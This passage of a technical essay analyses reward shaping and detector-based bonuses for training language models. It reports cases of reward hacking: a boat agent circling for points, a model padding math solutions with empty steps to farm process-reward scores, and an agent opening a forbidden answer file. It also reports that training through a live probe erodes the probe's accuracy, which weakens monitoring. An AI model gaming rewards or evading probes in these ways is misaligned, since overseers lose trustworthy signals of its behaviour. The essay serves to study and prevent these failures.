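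Φ(s, a) = −b(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = b(s, a). The shaping reward therefore matches the bonus on average. Since Φ starts at zero, they argued, the agent has nothing to add back when it acts.

They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start and a bonus for every move right or down. An agent with the plain bonus got worse over 100 episodes because it found loops that let it collect the bonus repeatedly. An agent with the converted bonus learned much faster than one with no bonus.

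There is reason to doubt this result. If the shaping reward equals the bonus on average, then an agent that maximises the total is maximising the task reward plus a plain bonus, however the designer arrived at it. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, located the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The agent has to add back the current value of Φ(s, a) at every step, because the initial value is correct only for the first action.

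The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, which hid the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid in which the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with the converted bonus did not settle on the shortest path, and more random exploration at the start didn't help. Adding back the current Φ fixed this, but with good advice the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during learning, so the agent adds back a lower number than it used for shaping, which discourages the recommended action.

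Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) is an alternative that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, and learns Φ from the advice as before. It picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a), where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero and the advice no longer has any influence. In the small grid, PIES found the shortest path despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. It also sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid and on a pole-balancing task.

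However, the researchers chose C to suit the advice, fading the bad advice over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50 in the small grid. A team that doesn't yet know how good its detector is can't make that choice. A trainer can also fade out a plain concept bonus by shrinking its multiple to zero and then continuing on the task reward alone. The guarantee applies only to this last phase, which must be long enough for the agent to unlearn whatever the bonus taught it.

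### Bonuses that depend on the past

A detector's score for a step may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Exploration bonuses have the same property, because they pay for novelty, and most of the work on this problem concerns them. Forbes and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged if, at every step t, the expected value of

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action taken at that step. The potential can then depend on anything, even on what happened in earlier episodes.

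Their first method gives the bonuses as usual until the last step, where it applies a penalty that cancels their discounted total. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode, that total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The penalty at the last step is 1.9/0.81 ≈ 2.35, which comes to 1.9 after discounting. The proof requires that the bonus for one step does not depend on later actions. A detector that reads a left-to-right language model's activations meets this condition if it scores each token as the model produces it, since the activations at a token reflect only the text up to that point. Rescoring early sentences after reading later ones would violate the condition.

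A more general method takes each bonus back after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. Forbes and colleagues compared these schemes in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent received the bonus for visiting squares it had seldom visited in that episode. The table shows the results at γ = 0.995 with the larger of the two bonuses tried at that discount. "Centred" means that the trainer subtracted the running average of the bonus, so that the amounts taken back would be close to zero on average.

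| Reward during training | Training steps to converge | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repayment at the end | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repayment at the end, centred | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repayment after 10 steps, centred | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repayment after 1 step, centred | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

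The plain bonus made the task learnable, but the agent wandered because it could get more reward by stalling to collect the bonus than by finishing. Deducting the bonus after a short delay kept most of the benefit and avoided the wandering. In the two rows where the bonus is deducted at the end, the methods have the same theoretical guarantee, yet one failed completely. Forbes and colleagues had warned that a large deduction on the last step can at first teach the agent that states near the end of an episode are bad, though in theory the agent eventually unlearns this.

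The approach did much worse at scale. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. Agents whose bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode never scored a point, though each version had only one run. They failed because the subtraction divides each bonus by a power of γ. At γ = 0.99, the amount subtracted for the first bonus in a 1,000-step episode is more than 20,000 times the bonus itself. Subtracting each bonus one step later, with ten runs per version, scored significantly below the plain bonus (p = 0.009 with centring and 0.031 without). PIES, which the researchers adapted to fade the bonus itself, did well early, but its score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, when the agent still needed it, and never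 recovered. Its final score was lower than the plain bonus's, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.059, 20 runs).

Their own method, ADOPS, adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best. One critic estimates future task reward and another estimates future bonus. Suppose the current policy has an estimated task value of 5 and an estimated bonus value of 1 in some state, for a total of 6. An inferior action has a task value of 4.5 and leads to a state with a bonus value of 1, or 0.9 after discounting. An immediate bonus of 0.4 brings this action's total to 5.8, still below 6, so the trainer leaves the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 2 would bring the total to 7.4, so the trainer cuts it to just under 0.6. For actions at least as good as the current policy, the trainer instead raises any bonus low enough to make them look worse.

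Unlike potential-based shaping, this allows total bonuses to differ between actions. It also doesn't require episodes to end. One variant, which phased in the correction gradually because the critics are unreliable early in training, beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs). This evidence is modest because it comes from one game and one of three variants. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about the kind of policy training settles on. It requires accurate critics too, and a team that has them may have little need for a hint.

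### Testing an added reward directly

With so many ways to go wrong, it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on how the designer built the reward. Jenner and colleagues prove that four conditions on an added reward F are equivalent. They state them for discounted tasks without an end, and each must hold for every environment consistent with what the designer knows and, where a task reward appears, for every task reward:

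1. Adding F leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.
2. Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.
3. If F is the only reward, every policy is optimal.
4. If F is the only reward, all available actions in any reachable state have the same optimal Q-value.

Training the agent on F alone, without the task reward, is one way to test the third condition. If the agent finds a way to raise its total reward, F is not harmless in general. If it doesn't find one, that is weaker evidence that F is harmless, because the agent may not have explored enough.

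The test can be sharper for language models because their transition rule is known exactly. The third condition then holds exactly when every finished response to a prompt receives the same total added reward. A team can sample a few hundred responses to one prompt and add up the shaping rewards for each. The totals should be identical apart from rounding error. A plain bonus fails this test, and so does shaping with a leftover final potential. The test can also reveal clipping, the indexing error and scores from mixed detector versions. A failure shows that F would change the best policy for some task reward, though not necessarily for the one in use.

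Where different routes can lead to the same state, Jenner and colleagues offer a local check that takes less computation. It compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end, and the discounted sum of the added rewards must be equal for both. For example, a coding agent might run the tests and then write the documentation, or do the same in the opposite order, and arrive in the same state either way. A plain bonus fails the check if the detector scores "tests run" and "documentation written" differently. Passing the check everywhere shows that F is harmless, provided that any two moves from the same state can always be continued to a common next state.

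The local check is useless for the token-by-token version of a language model. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so there are no pairs of routes to compare, and every reward passes the check, including a plain bonus.

### What a finite run reaches

A reward can pass all these checks and still lead to a different policy than training on the task reward would, because invariance applies to the optimal policy and real runs stop before reaching it. In Forbes and colleagues' 2024 experiments, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 moves away. Without a bonus, it found the shortest path in about 500 episodes. After 5,000 episodes with converted exploration bonuses, only the versions with a one-step delay reached the shortest path in every run. The other versions had the same guarantee, but some of their runs ended with longer routes.

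*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested the potential-based form on a simulated humanoid learning to run. It compared training with no extra rewards, with direct bonuses for upright posture, body height and symmetrical joints, and with the same quantities as potentials, running each case ten times. Potentials sped up learning only marginally, although earlier studies on simple problems had reported large gains. Their main advantage was that they were much less sensitive to the scale of the reward, which made them easier to tune. For a concept reward, this could matter more than learning speed, since a team rarely knows in advance how heavily to weight the reward.

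The benchmark did not keep the exact guarantee, however. The agent's discount factor was 0.99, but Jeon and colleagues used 1 in the shaping formula because training was more stable that way. With 0.99 in the formula, an improvement in potential from 0.800 to 0.805 earns 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800 ≈ −0.003, so the agent pays a small penalty for getting better. The cost of using 1 is easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

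The bracketed term is proper shaping, and the remainder is a plain bonus of one hundredth of the potential per step. This bonus is small compared with a direct bonus on the same scale, but it grows with the multiple, so a very large multiple could still change the best policy.

Jeon and colleagues scored all three cases only on the rewards they had in common. A team that adds a concept reward as a hint can do the same by training several runs with it and several without it, then comparing them on task reward alone.

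## Estimating how far a plain concept bonus moves the agent

Many teams use a plain bonus anyway, either because it takes one line of code or because they want the concept for its own sake, which shaping cannot give them. The bonus is λc, where c is the detector's score from 0 to 1 and λ is the multiplier. How much task return the agent gives up depends on λ and on how often it can collect the bonus. In the best-known failures, the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly.

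### Rewards that agents collected repeatedly

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the circling cyclist mentioned earlier, which had to keep its balance as well as ride to the goal. Its circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to the passage that Klassen quotes. The cyclist earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty for riding away again.

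Parr describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The task reward is for scoring goals, and the added reward is for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Ng, Harada and Russell trace well-known "bugs" of this kind to added rewards that are not potential-based.

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI describe an agent trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward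 that was not potential-based and changed the optimal policy. This fits the designers' intentions better than the actual training set-up, in which finishing the race earned no direct reward. With no separate task reward, a smaller reward per target would have led to the same circling.

In all three cases the measurement was accurate. The robot really did touch the ball, so a better sensor would not have helped.

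### Step scores in mathematical reasoning

Language models have shown the same failure when trained with process reward models, which are networks that score each step of a written solution for correctness. These networks are closely related to concept detectors. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) first trained a new output layer on a frozen language model, much as one trains a probe, and then trained the whole network.

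*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used PPO, a policy-gradient method with a critic, to train a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step earned its score from the process reward model, at most 1. Six needless steps that score 0.9 each therefore earn 5.4, more than the 5 for a correct answer.

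The model learned to write steps that scored well without containing any mathematics. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji, but each still scored between 0.12 and 0.20 and added to the total, which reached 146.42. The untrained model had solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a standard benchmark. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the training data and fell further with later passes.

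To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and padded it with lines such as "Step done" or with copies of a middle step. The padded versions received far more reward than the original, even with a fixed penalty for each step.

One of their remedies, Delta, rewards differences between scores, so it looks like potential-based shaping. Let rₖ be the score of the solution up to step k. Delta gives step k a reward of rₖ − rₖ₊₁, except that the next-to-last step receives its full score and the last step receives no reward. The rewards from step k onwards add up to rₖ, so padding no longer accumulates reward.

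Potential-based shaping with γ = 1 would instead give step k a reward of rₖ − rₖ₋₁ and subtract the final potential at the end. The rewards from step k onwards would then sum to −rₖ₋₁, which is already fixed when the agent chooses step k. Under Delta, they sum to the score of the step the agent is choosing, because the deduction for that score goes to the step before. Delta matches the action-dependent potential that Behboudian and colleagues describe, with Φ(s, a) = −rₖ, but omits the correction such a potential needs when the agent acts.

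Delta is therefore a bounded bonus that can still change the agent's choices. Suppose a correct answer earns 5, and the agent can choose between two next steps. The first scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 50% of the time, while the second scores 0.3 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. Under Delta, the first is worth 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and the second 0.3 + 3 = 3.3, so training favours the step that succeeds less often. Under potential-based shaping, the second would stay ahead by 0.5.

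Delta stopped the collapse and reached 30.7% accuracy. Gao and colleagues' other remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it are penalized. Using both gave 31.4%, compared with 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models, the combination changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points relative to that baseline. The remedies clearly prevented harm, but the evidence that the step scores then helped is weak.

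### Later attempts to use step scores

Cheng and colleagues blamed adding up step scores. In one of their training examples, the first three steps planned the solution and scored well, while the calculation that followed contained errors and scored badly. Summing made the planning more probable and the calculation less so, and the model learned to plan without solving anything. They replaced the sum with the lowest step score, which stays within the range of a single score however long the solution is. Training with sums collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum matched the results of training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. They also observed models that cut their solutions to one step or none. Their best model used some checked answers alongside the step scores.

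Preventing accumulation is not always enough. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers over dozens of turns. A language-model judge scored each turn, and the trainer compared that score only with scores for the same turn in other attempts, so a longer episode did not automatically earn more. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on these scores, the agent at first used its tools better and inspected the footage more, but later it reasoned excessively and made redundant tool calls. The judge's scores kept rising while the quality of the finished edits fell.

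Zhao and colleagues then kept the weight at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and trained on the finished edits alone for the last 20. The overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on finished edits throughout and 0.284 for the untrained model. Most of the benefit came from the longest tasks, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. Each figure averages four evaluations of a final model, so we can tell little about how much a second training run would differ. Still, the result suggests that a concept reward can be useful early in training and harmful later.

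Other recent work starts from potentials but does not always preserve policy invariance. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a bonus for good reasoning as policy-invariant, but in its derivation the added rewards for a response sum to the score of the finished response. This sum is the leftover final potential discussed earlier, and it makes the reward a plain bonus. *SHAPE* (2026) builds its step rewards from potentials with a discount factor that varies with length, whereas the theorem requires the task's own fixed discount. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers who use language models to shape rewards either adopt the potential form or justify not using it. That is sensible advice for rewards meant only as hints, but a designer who wants the reward to change the agent's goal already has that justification.

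### A limit on the lost task return

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) observes that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which course of events the agent prefers. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let C(π) be its expected discounted sum of detector scores. Training with the bonus maximises J(π) + λC(π). Call the best policy for the task alone π*, and the best policy with the bonus π_b. Because π_b is best on the combined reward,

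J(π_b) + λC(π_b) ≥ J(π*) + λC(π*).

Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π_b) ≤ λ[C(π_b) − C(π*)].

The left side is the task return that the agent loses because of the bonus. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so C lies between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most λ/(1 − γ). If the trainer gives the bonus once per response, without discounting, C lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is at most λ.

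How often the agent receives the bonus can matter more than λ. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and λ = 0.01. If the agent receives the bonus once, it can reduce the task reward by at most 0.01. If the agent receives it at every step with γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 1, the full reward for a correct answer. With γ = 1 and at most N steps, the limit is λN. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, each step could earn a fifth of the reward for a correct answer, so with six or more steps the limit exceeded the total task reward.

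No smaller limit holds in general. In the earlier example, the agent reviews forever once its bonus passes 0.5, which loses it a task return of 5. At that threshold, λ/(1 − γ) is also 5.

A detector that gives every step a score of about 0.9 is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because only differences between scores then matter. If the agent decides when to stop, the bonus rewards it for carrying on, since each further step earns about 0.9 and stopping earns 0. Subtracting 0.9 from every score removes that incentive but creates a milder one to finish early, because any step that scored below 0.9 now earns a negative bonus, which the agent can avoid by stopping.

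Real training does not find the exact optimum. If the trained policy falls short of the best combined reward by ε, the limit on lost task return rises by ε. The same argument works with an existing model in place of π*. For example, if a model trained without the bonus has an average score of 0.6, the score can rise by at most 0.4. With a bonus added once per episode and λ = 0.1, a new model that does at least as well as the old one on the combined reward loses at most 0.04 of task return. A team can calculate this limit before training, using only the old model's responses and the detector.

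The calculation assumes λ is the bonus's weight in the reward the agent actually maximises. Zhao and colleagues standardised the step scores and the final scores separately before adding them, so their weight of 0.5 does not correspond to half a point of reward. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, as described earlier, which changes the bonus's effective weight.

However bad the detector is, the limit holds, so even an agent that fools it completely gives up at most λ of task return for a one-time bonus. But the limit covers only what the task reward measures. If the task reward is a set of software tests, a one-time bonus of 0.01 can lower the pass rate by at most one percentage point. It could still change everything the tests don't measure, such as whether the code is readable or the agent's report is true, because any bonus above zero is enough to favor one option over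 another with the same task reward.

### Known and uncertain answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the trainer adds the bonus once per response. If λ is below 1, a right answer with the lowest possible score earns 1, while a wrong answer with the highest possible score earns only λ. So an agent that knows a right answer earns more by giving it than by giving an answer it knows is wrong.

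With partial credit, λ has to be smaller than the smallest difference in task reward that the team cares about. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests might earn 0.95, and a bonus of 0.1 could lift it above a program that passes all 20 but earns no bonus.

The guarantee fails when the agent is unsure which answer is right, as it usually is on problems worth training on. It then chooses between approaches, and one with success probability p and concept score c has value p + λc. With λ = 0.1, a direct approach that succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.1 has value 0.81. An approach that sounds more careful, succeeds 75% of the time and scores 0.9 has value 0.84, so the agent does better by choosing it and losing five percentage points of accuracy. In general, the agent will accept a drop in success probability of up to λ times the gain in concept score.

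On hard problems, the bonus can lead the agent to abandon the task. Suppose a serious attempt succeeds 3% of the time and scores 0 on the concept, while a polished response that reaches no answer scores 1. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the expected reward is 0.03 for the attempt and 0.1 for the polished response. If one problem in ten is like this, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points. A team could easily mistake that for noise, even though the agent has stopped trying on the problems where further learning would be most valuable.

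### How a KL penalty spreads the effect

Without a KL penalty, a small bonus may leave the best policy exactly as it was. With one, every bonus has some effect, unless the detector gives all responses the same score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the reason in a few lines. For a single prompt, training chooses a probability π(y) for each response y to maximise the sum of

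π(y) · [R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where R(y) is the total reward, π_ref is the reference model, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

R(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + ν = 0,

where ν is a constant that keeps the total at 1. Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), the formula that Lambert's textbook gives. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had this result by 2007, and research on language models largely rediscovered it.

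If R(y) is the task reward plus λc, the bonus multiplies the weight of each response by exp(λc/β). With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a response with c = 1 becomes exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one with c = 0, if both have the same task reward and are equally probable under the reference model. The task reward gives a right answer a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million, over a wrong one. At this setting, the bonus therefore mostly changes which right answers the model gives and seldom changes whether its answer is right.

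The ratio λ/β is therefore more informative than λ alone. In the table, λ is fixed at 0.1 and all responses are assumed to have the same task reward. The last two columns show how often the agent comes to give responses with c = 1 if all other responses have c = 0.

| β | Factor for c = 1 over c = 0 | Share that starts at 10% | Share that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% | 1.2 in a million |
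| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | more than 99.9% | about 2% |

The last column matters most for a detector with blind spots. A bonus given once per response can make any response, or type of response, at most exp(λ/β) times as probable as it is at the optimum for the task reward alone. If a strange phrasing that fools the detector is very rare without the bonus, it stays rare at the optimum for β = 0.05, but at β = 0.01 it could become common.

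When each step earns a bonus, these factors multiply. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.1 and gave a reward of up to 1 per step, so each extra step with a full score multiplied a response's weight by exp(10), about 22,000. Adding such a step was worthwhile unless it made the response more than 22,000 times less probable under the reference model. Their KL penalty was therefore far too weak to prevent padding.

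*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model. The paper predicts that training then tends to concentrate on a small number of valid outputs. When the task reward is 1 or 0, all correct answers earn the same task reward, so a concept bonus determines which ones the agent keeps producing. With no KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring correct answers, even if λ is tiny. Real runs stop before that point, so the number of updates partly limits the shift, as the penalty otherwise would.

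### When a proxy cannot be hacked

These limits leave open whether some choice of detector and λ could make the bonus completely safe. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied this for any proxy, meaning a reward used in training in place of the true one. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy return but lower the true return.

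Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If cleaning a room is all or nothing, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, has a true return and a proxy return of 0.5. Always cleaning just the kitchen is better, with a true return of 1, but its proxy return is 0.

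This happens in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, an unhackable proxy must either rate all policies equal or rank them exactly as the true reward does, unless the true reward itself rates them all equal. The argument is simplest if the agent may toss a weighted coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole episode. Suppose that neither reward rates all policies equal and that the two never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Let the agent follow the best one with probability q and the worst one otherwise. As q rises from 0 to 1, both returns rise steadily, so any other policy X ties with the mixture at some value q₁ under the true reward and at some value q₂ under the proxy. If q₁ is smaller than q₂, a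 mixture with q halfway between them scores higher than X on the true reward and lower on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. If q₁ is larger, the same happens in reverse. So q₁ must equal q₂ for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not avoid the problem. But for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs non-trivially from the true reward, though it may not be the one a designer has in mind.

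When the concept bonus serves as a hint, the true reward is the task reward and the proxy is the task reward plus λc, where c is the concept score. The two can rank all policies the same way only if the expected total concept score is the same for every policy or is a linear function of task return. Such a score adds no information about which policy is better. Any plain bonus that does add information is hackable, whatever the size of λ.

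When the concept is a goal, the true reward includes the concept itself, and the proxy includes the detector's score for it. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the proxy ranks policies correctly here either. Even if a detector caught exactly 80% of every kind of false claim, with no false alarms, the proxy would give truthfulness slightly too little weight compared with the task and would rank some pair of policies in the wrong order.

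The theorem shows only that a misranked pair exists, not that training will reach it or that the difference is large enough to matter. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, partly because it counts good behaviours that the proxy undervalues, which an agent may never encounter. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the available policies or the optimization. A small λ/β limits the optimization.

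*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of hacking that suits a small bonus better. A proxy that correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour is hackable if optimizing it leads to a lower true return than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. Under it, the earlier limit can rule out hacking of the task reward. Suppose the base model solves 60% of problems, the best policy for the task alone would solve 80%, and the trainer pays a bonus of at most 0.1 once per response. The best policy with the bonus then solves at least 70%, which is still above the base model. With a bonus of 0.3, the limit drops to 50% and no longer rules out a policy that does worse than the base model.

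## Choosing which network the detector reads

The limits worked out so far rest on the assumption that the detector's score depends only on the response. That is true only if training doesn't change the network whose activations the detector reads. The three main candidates for this network are the agent being trained, a frozen copy of the agent from before training, and the reward model, a separate network that many teams already use to predict how people would rate a response.

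Only the agent's own activations can show how it arrived at its answer. A frozen copy or a reward model processes the finished text, which is enough for a concept that shows in the words, such as a false date, but may not be enough for one that concerns the agent's reasons. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications. An outside reader can see that an application mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the model's score depends on it. The drawback of reading the agent's own activations is that training can change them.

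### Two routes from the score to the weights

Let R(y) be the task reward for a response y, λ the multiplier (negative if the concept is unwanted), θ the agent's weights and c(y, θ) the detector's score. Training tries to raise the expected value of

R(y) + λc(y, θ)

over the responses that the agent samples. With a frozen detector, c depends only on the text, while with a live one it also depends on θ.

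The gradient of this expected value has two parts, which Fel and colleagues write out in a similar form:

E[(R(y) + λc(y, θ)) · ∇log π(y)] + λE[∇c(y, θ)].

Here E is the average over sampled responses, π(y) is the probability the agent assigns to y, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which changes how often the agent writes each response. The second part changes a response's score without changing its words, and it is zero when the detector is frozen.

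With a live detector, the team can either backpropagate through the detector or use its score as a reward. Backpropagation includes the second part, because the training code computes the derivative of the score through the probe and into the layers below it. If the team uses the score as a reward, the code treats it as a fixed number and uses only the first part.

Suppose an agent trained with GRPO writes the same false sentence four times, and a factual-error detector scores it 0.9 each time. If the score is used as a reward, all four rewards are equal and the update is zero. If the score is backpropagated instead, the weights still change to bring the sentence's score below 0.9, and this can happen without changing a word of the output. In principle, an agent could avoid the whole penalty this way.

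Using the score as a reward puts weaker pressure on the activations, because the update is not designed to change the score of a given text. Some pressure remains because the layers below the detector supply both the activations it reads and the information later layers use to choose the next token. An update that makes one response less probable therefore also shifts the activations for other texts. If that shift happens to lower the score of some kind of false claim, those claims are penalized less from then on, and the policy gradient can make them more common.

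Activations also shift when training doesn't involve a detector. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe on a base model to recognise problems whose answer can be derived, with positive scores meaning "derivable", then applied it unchanged to versions of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. In ten of these runs, problems without a derivable answer had average scores between +2 and +13, which put them on the wrong side of the cutoff. Derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27, and the probe still ranked the two kinds well, with AUROCs from 0.92 to 0.99. Shifts like these would still change a plain bonus, because it depends on the scores' values.

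Ordinary drift may be easy to correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes running the same texts through the old and new versions of a network and fitting an affine map (a linear transformation plus a constant) between the two sets of activations. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested and needed no new labels.

### How much damage each route does

Fel and colleagues compared the routes on a number puzzle, using GRPO to train the language model Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was also stored in a file it was told not to open. With task reward alone, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising a detector's score for forbidden actions almost eliminated this, whether the researchers backpropagated through a live detector, included a live detector's score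 in the reward or used a frozen reader. By the end of training, the penalised agents solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly.

The original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates with backpropagation, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the other variants it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Much of that smaller fall is probably ordinary drift, since a frozen reader puts no direct pressure on the agent's activations. New probes trained on the finished models reached 0.97–0.98 in every case, so the models still encoded the difference between forbidden and permitted actions.

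A second experiment replaced the task reward with the concept reward to try to stop models from answering harmful requests. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how well a probe trained on the original model still works on the model after training.

| Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
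|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Backpropagation through a live probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Live detector's score as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Frozen detector's score as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The two reward rows used a simpler detector, based on the difference between average activations for harmful and safe answers. This difference in detectors doesn't explain the gap in the last column, because the probe from the backpropagation runs kept an AUROC of 0.84–0.86 when Fel and colleagues used its score as a reward instead. They also added backpropagation through a live probe to a training loss that read only the frozen model. With that addition, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.67 instead of 0.82, and on a version of Llama 3 it was 0.74 instead of 0.84.

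Each setting was run only once, but as in the number puzzle, backpropagation caused most of the damage. The runs show no measurable difference between using a live detector as a reward and using a frozen one. The argument above is the reason to expect a difference, and a longer run might show it. The models in the reward rows were less harmful, but they also refused more safe requests.

When the agents from the number puzzle moved on to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, those trained with the frozen reader solved 71% honestly, against 48–60% for those trained with live detectors. This also appears to favour frozen readers, but the one in that experiment was a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so its size may explain the gain.

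### A frozen copy that rewards corrections

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, to repair its own false claims, using a frozen copy of the model. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The prompts came from LongFact++, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, checked nearly five million claims in Gemma's answers and marked 23% as unsupported.

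The researchers trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations. A localization probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates whether the claim is false. If that estimate reaches 0.7, the agent reconsiders the claim in a separate context and chooses to maintain, correct or retract it. A correction probe or a retraction probe then scores what it wrote, and only these scores enter the reward. During training, all four probes read the frozen copy.

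The original Gemma rates each response for legibility and substance, and these two ratings multiply the probe's score. They mostly act as gates. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and a vague one earns 0. A response that passes earns the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so the trainer multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65 and adjusted that reward during training, aiming for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions.

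Training ran for 360 steps with a KL penalty of weight 0.02. The trainer replaced the reference model with the current agent every 192 steps, so the penalty limited how far the agent moved since the last replacement, not since the start of training.

The cost comparison given earlier, $3,818 against $344,064 for the first 300 steps, assumes 32,768 scored responses per step and a price of $35 per thousand Gemini searches. In their web summary, Prasad and colleagues give a lower figure for the probes, about $2,500 for all 360 steps. Neither figure for the probes includes the cost of the labels. Gemini checked the claims twice in batches of ten and graded about 660,000 attempted repairs. At one paid search per request, this labeling would cost roughly $58,000. The method would still be several times cheaper than using Gemini throughout, and a team could reuse the probes in later runs.

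### Where the 58% reduction came from

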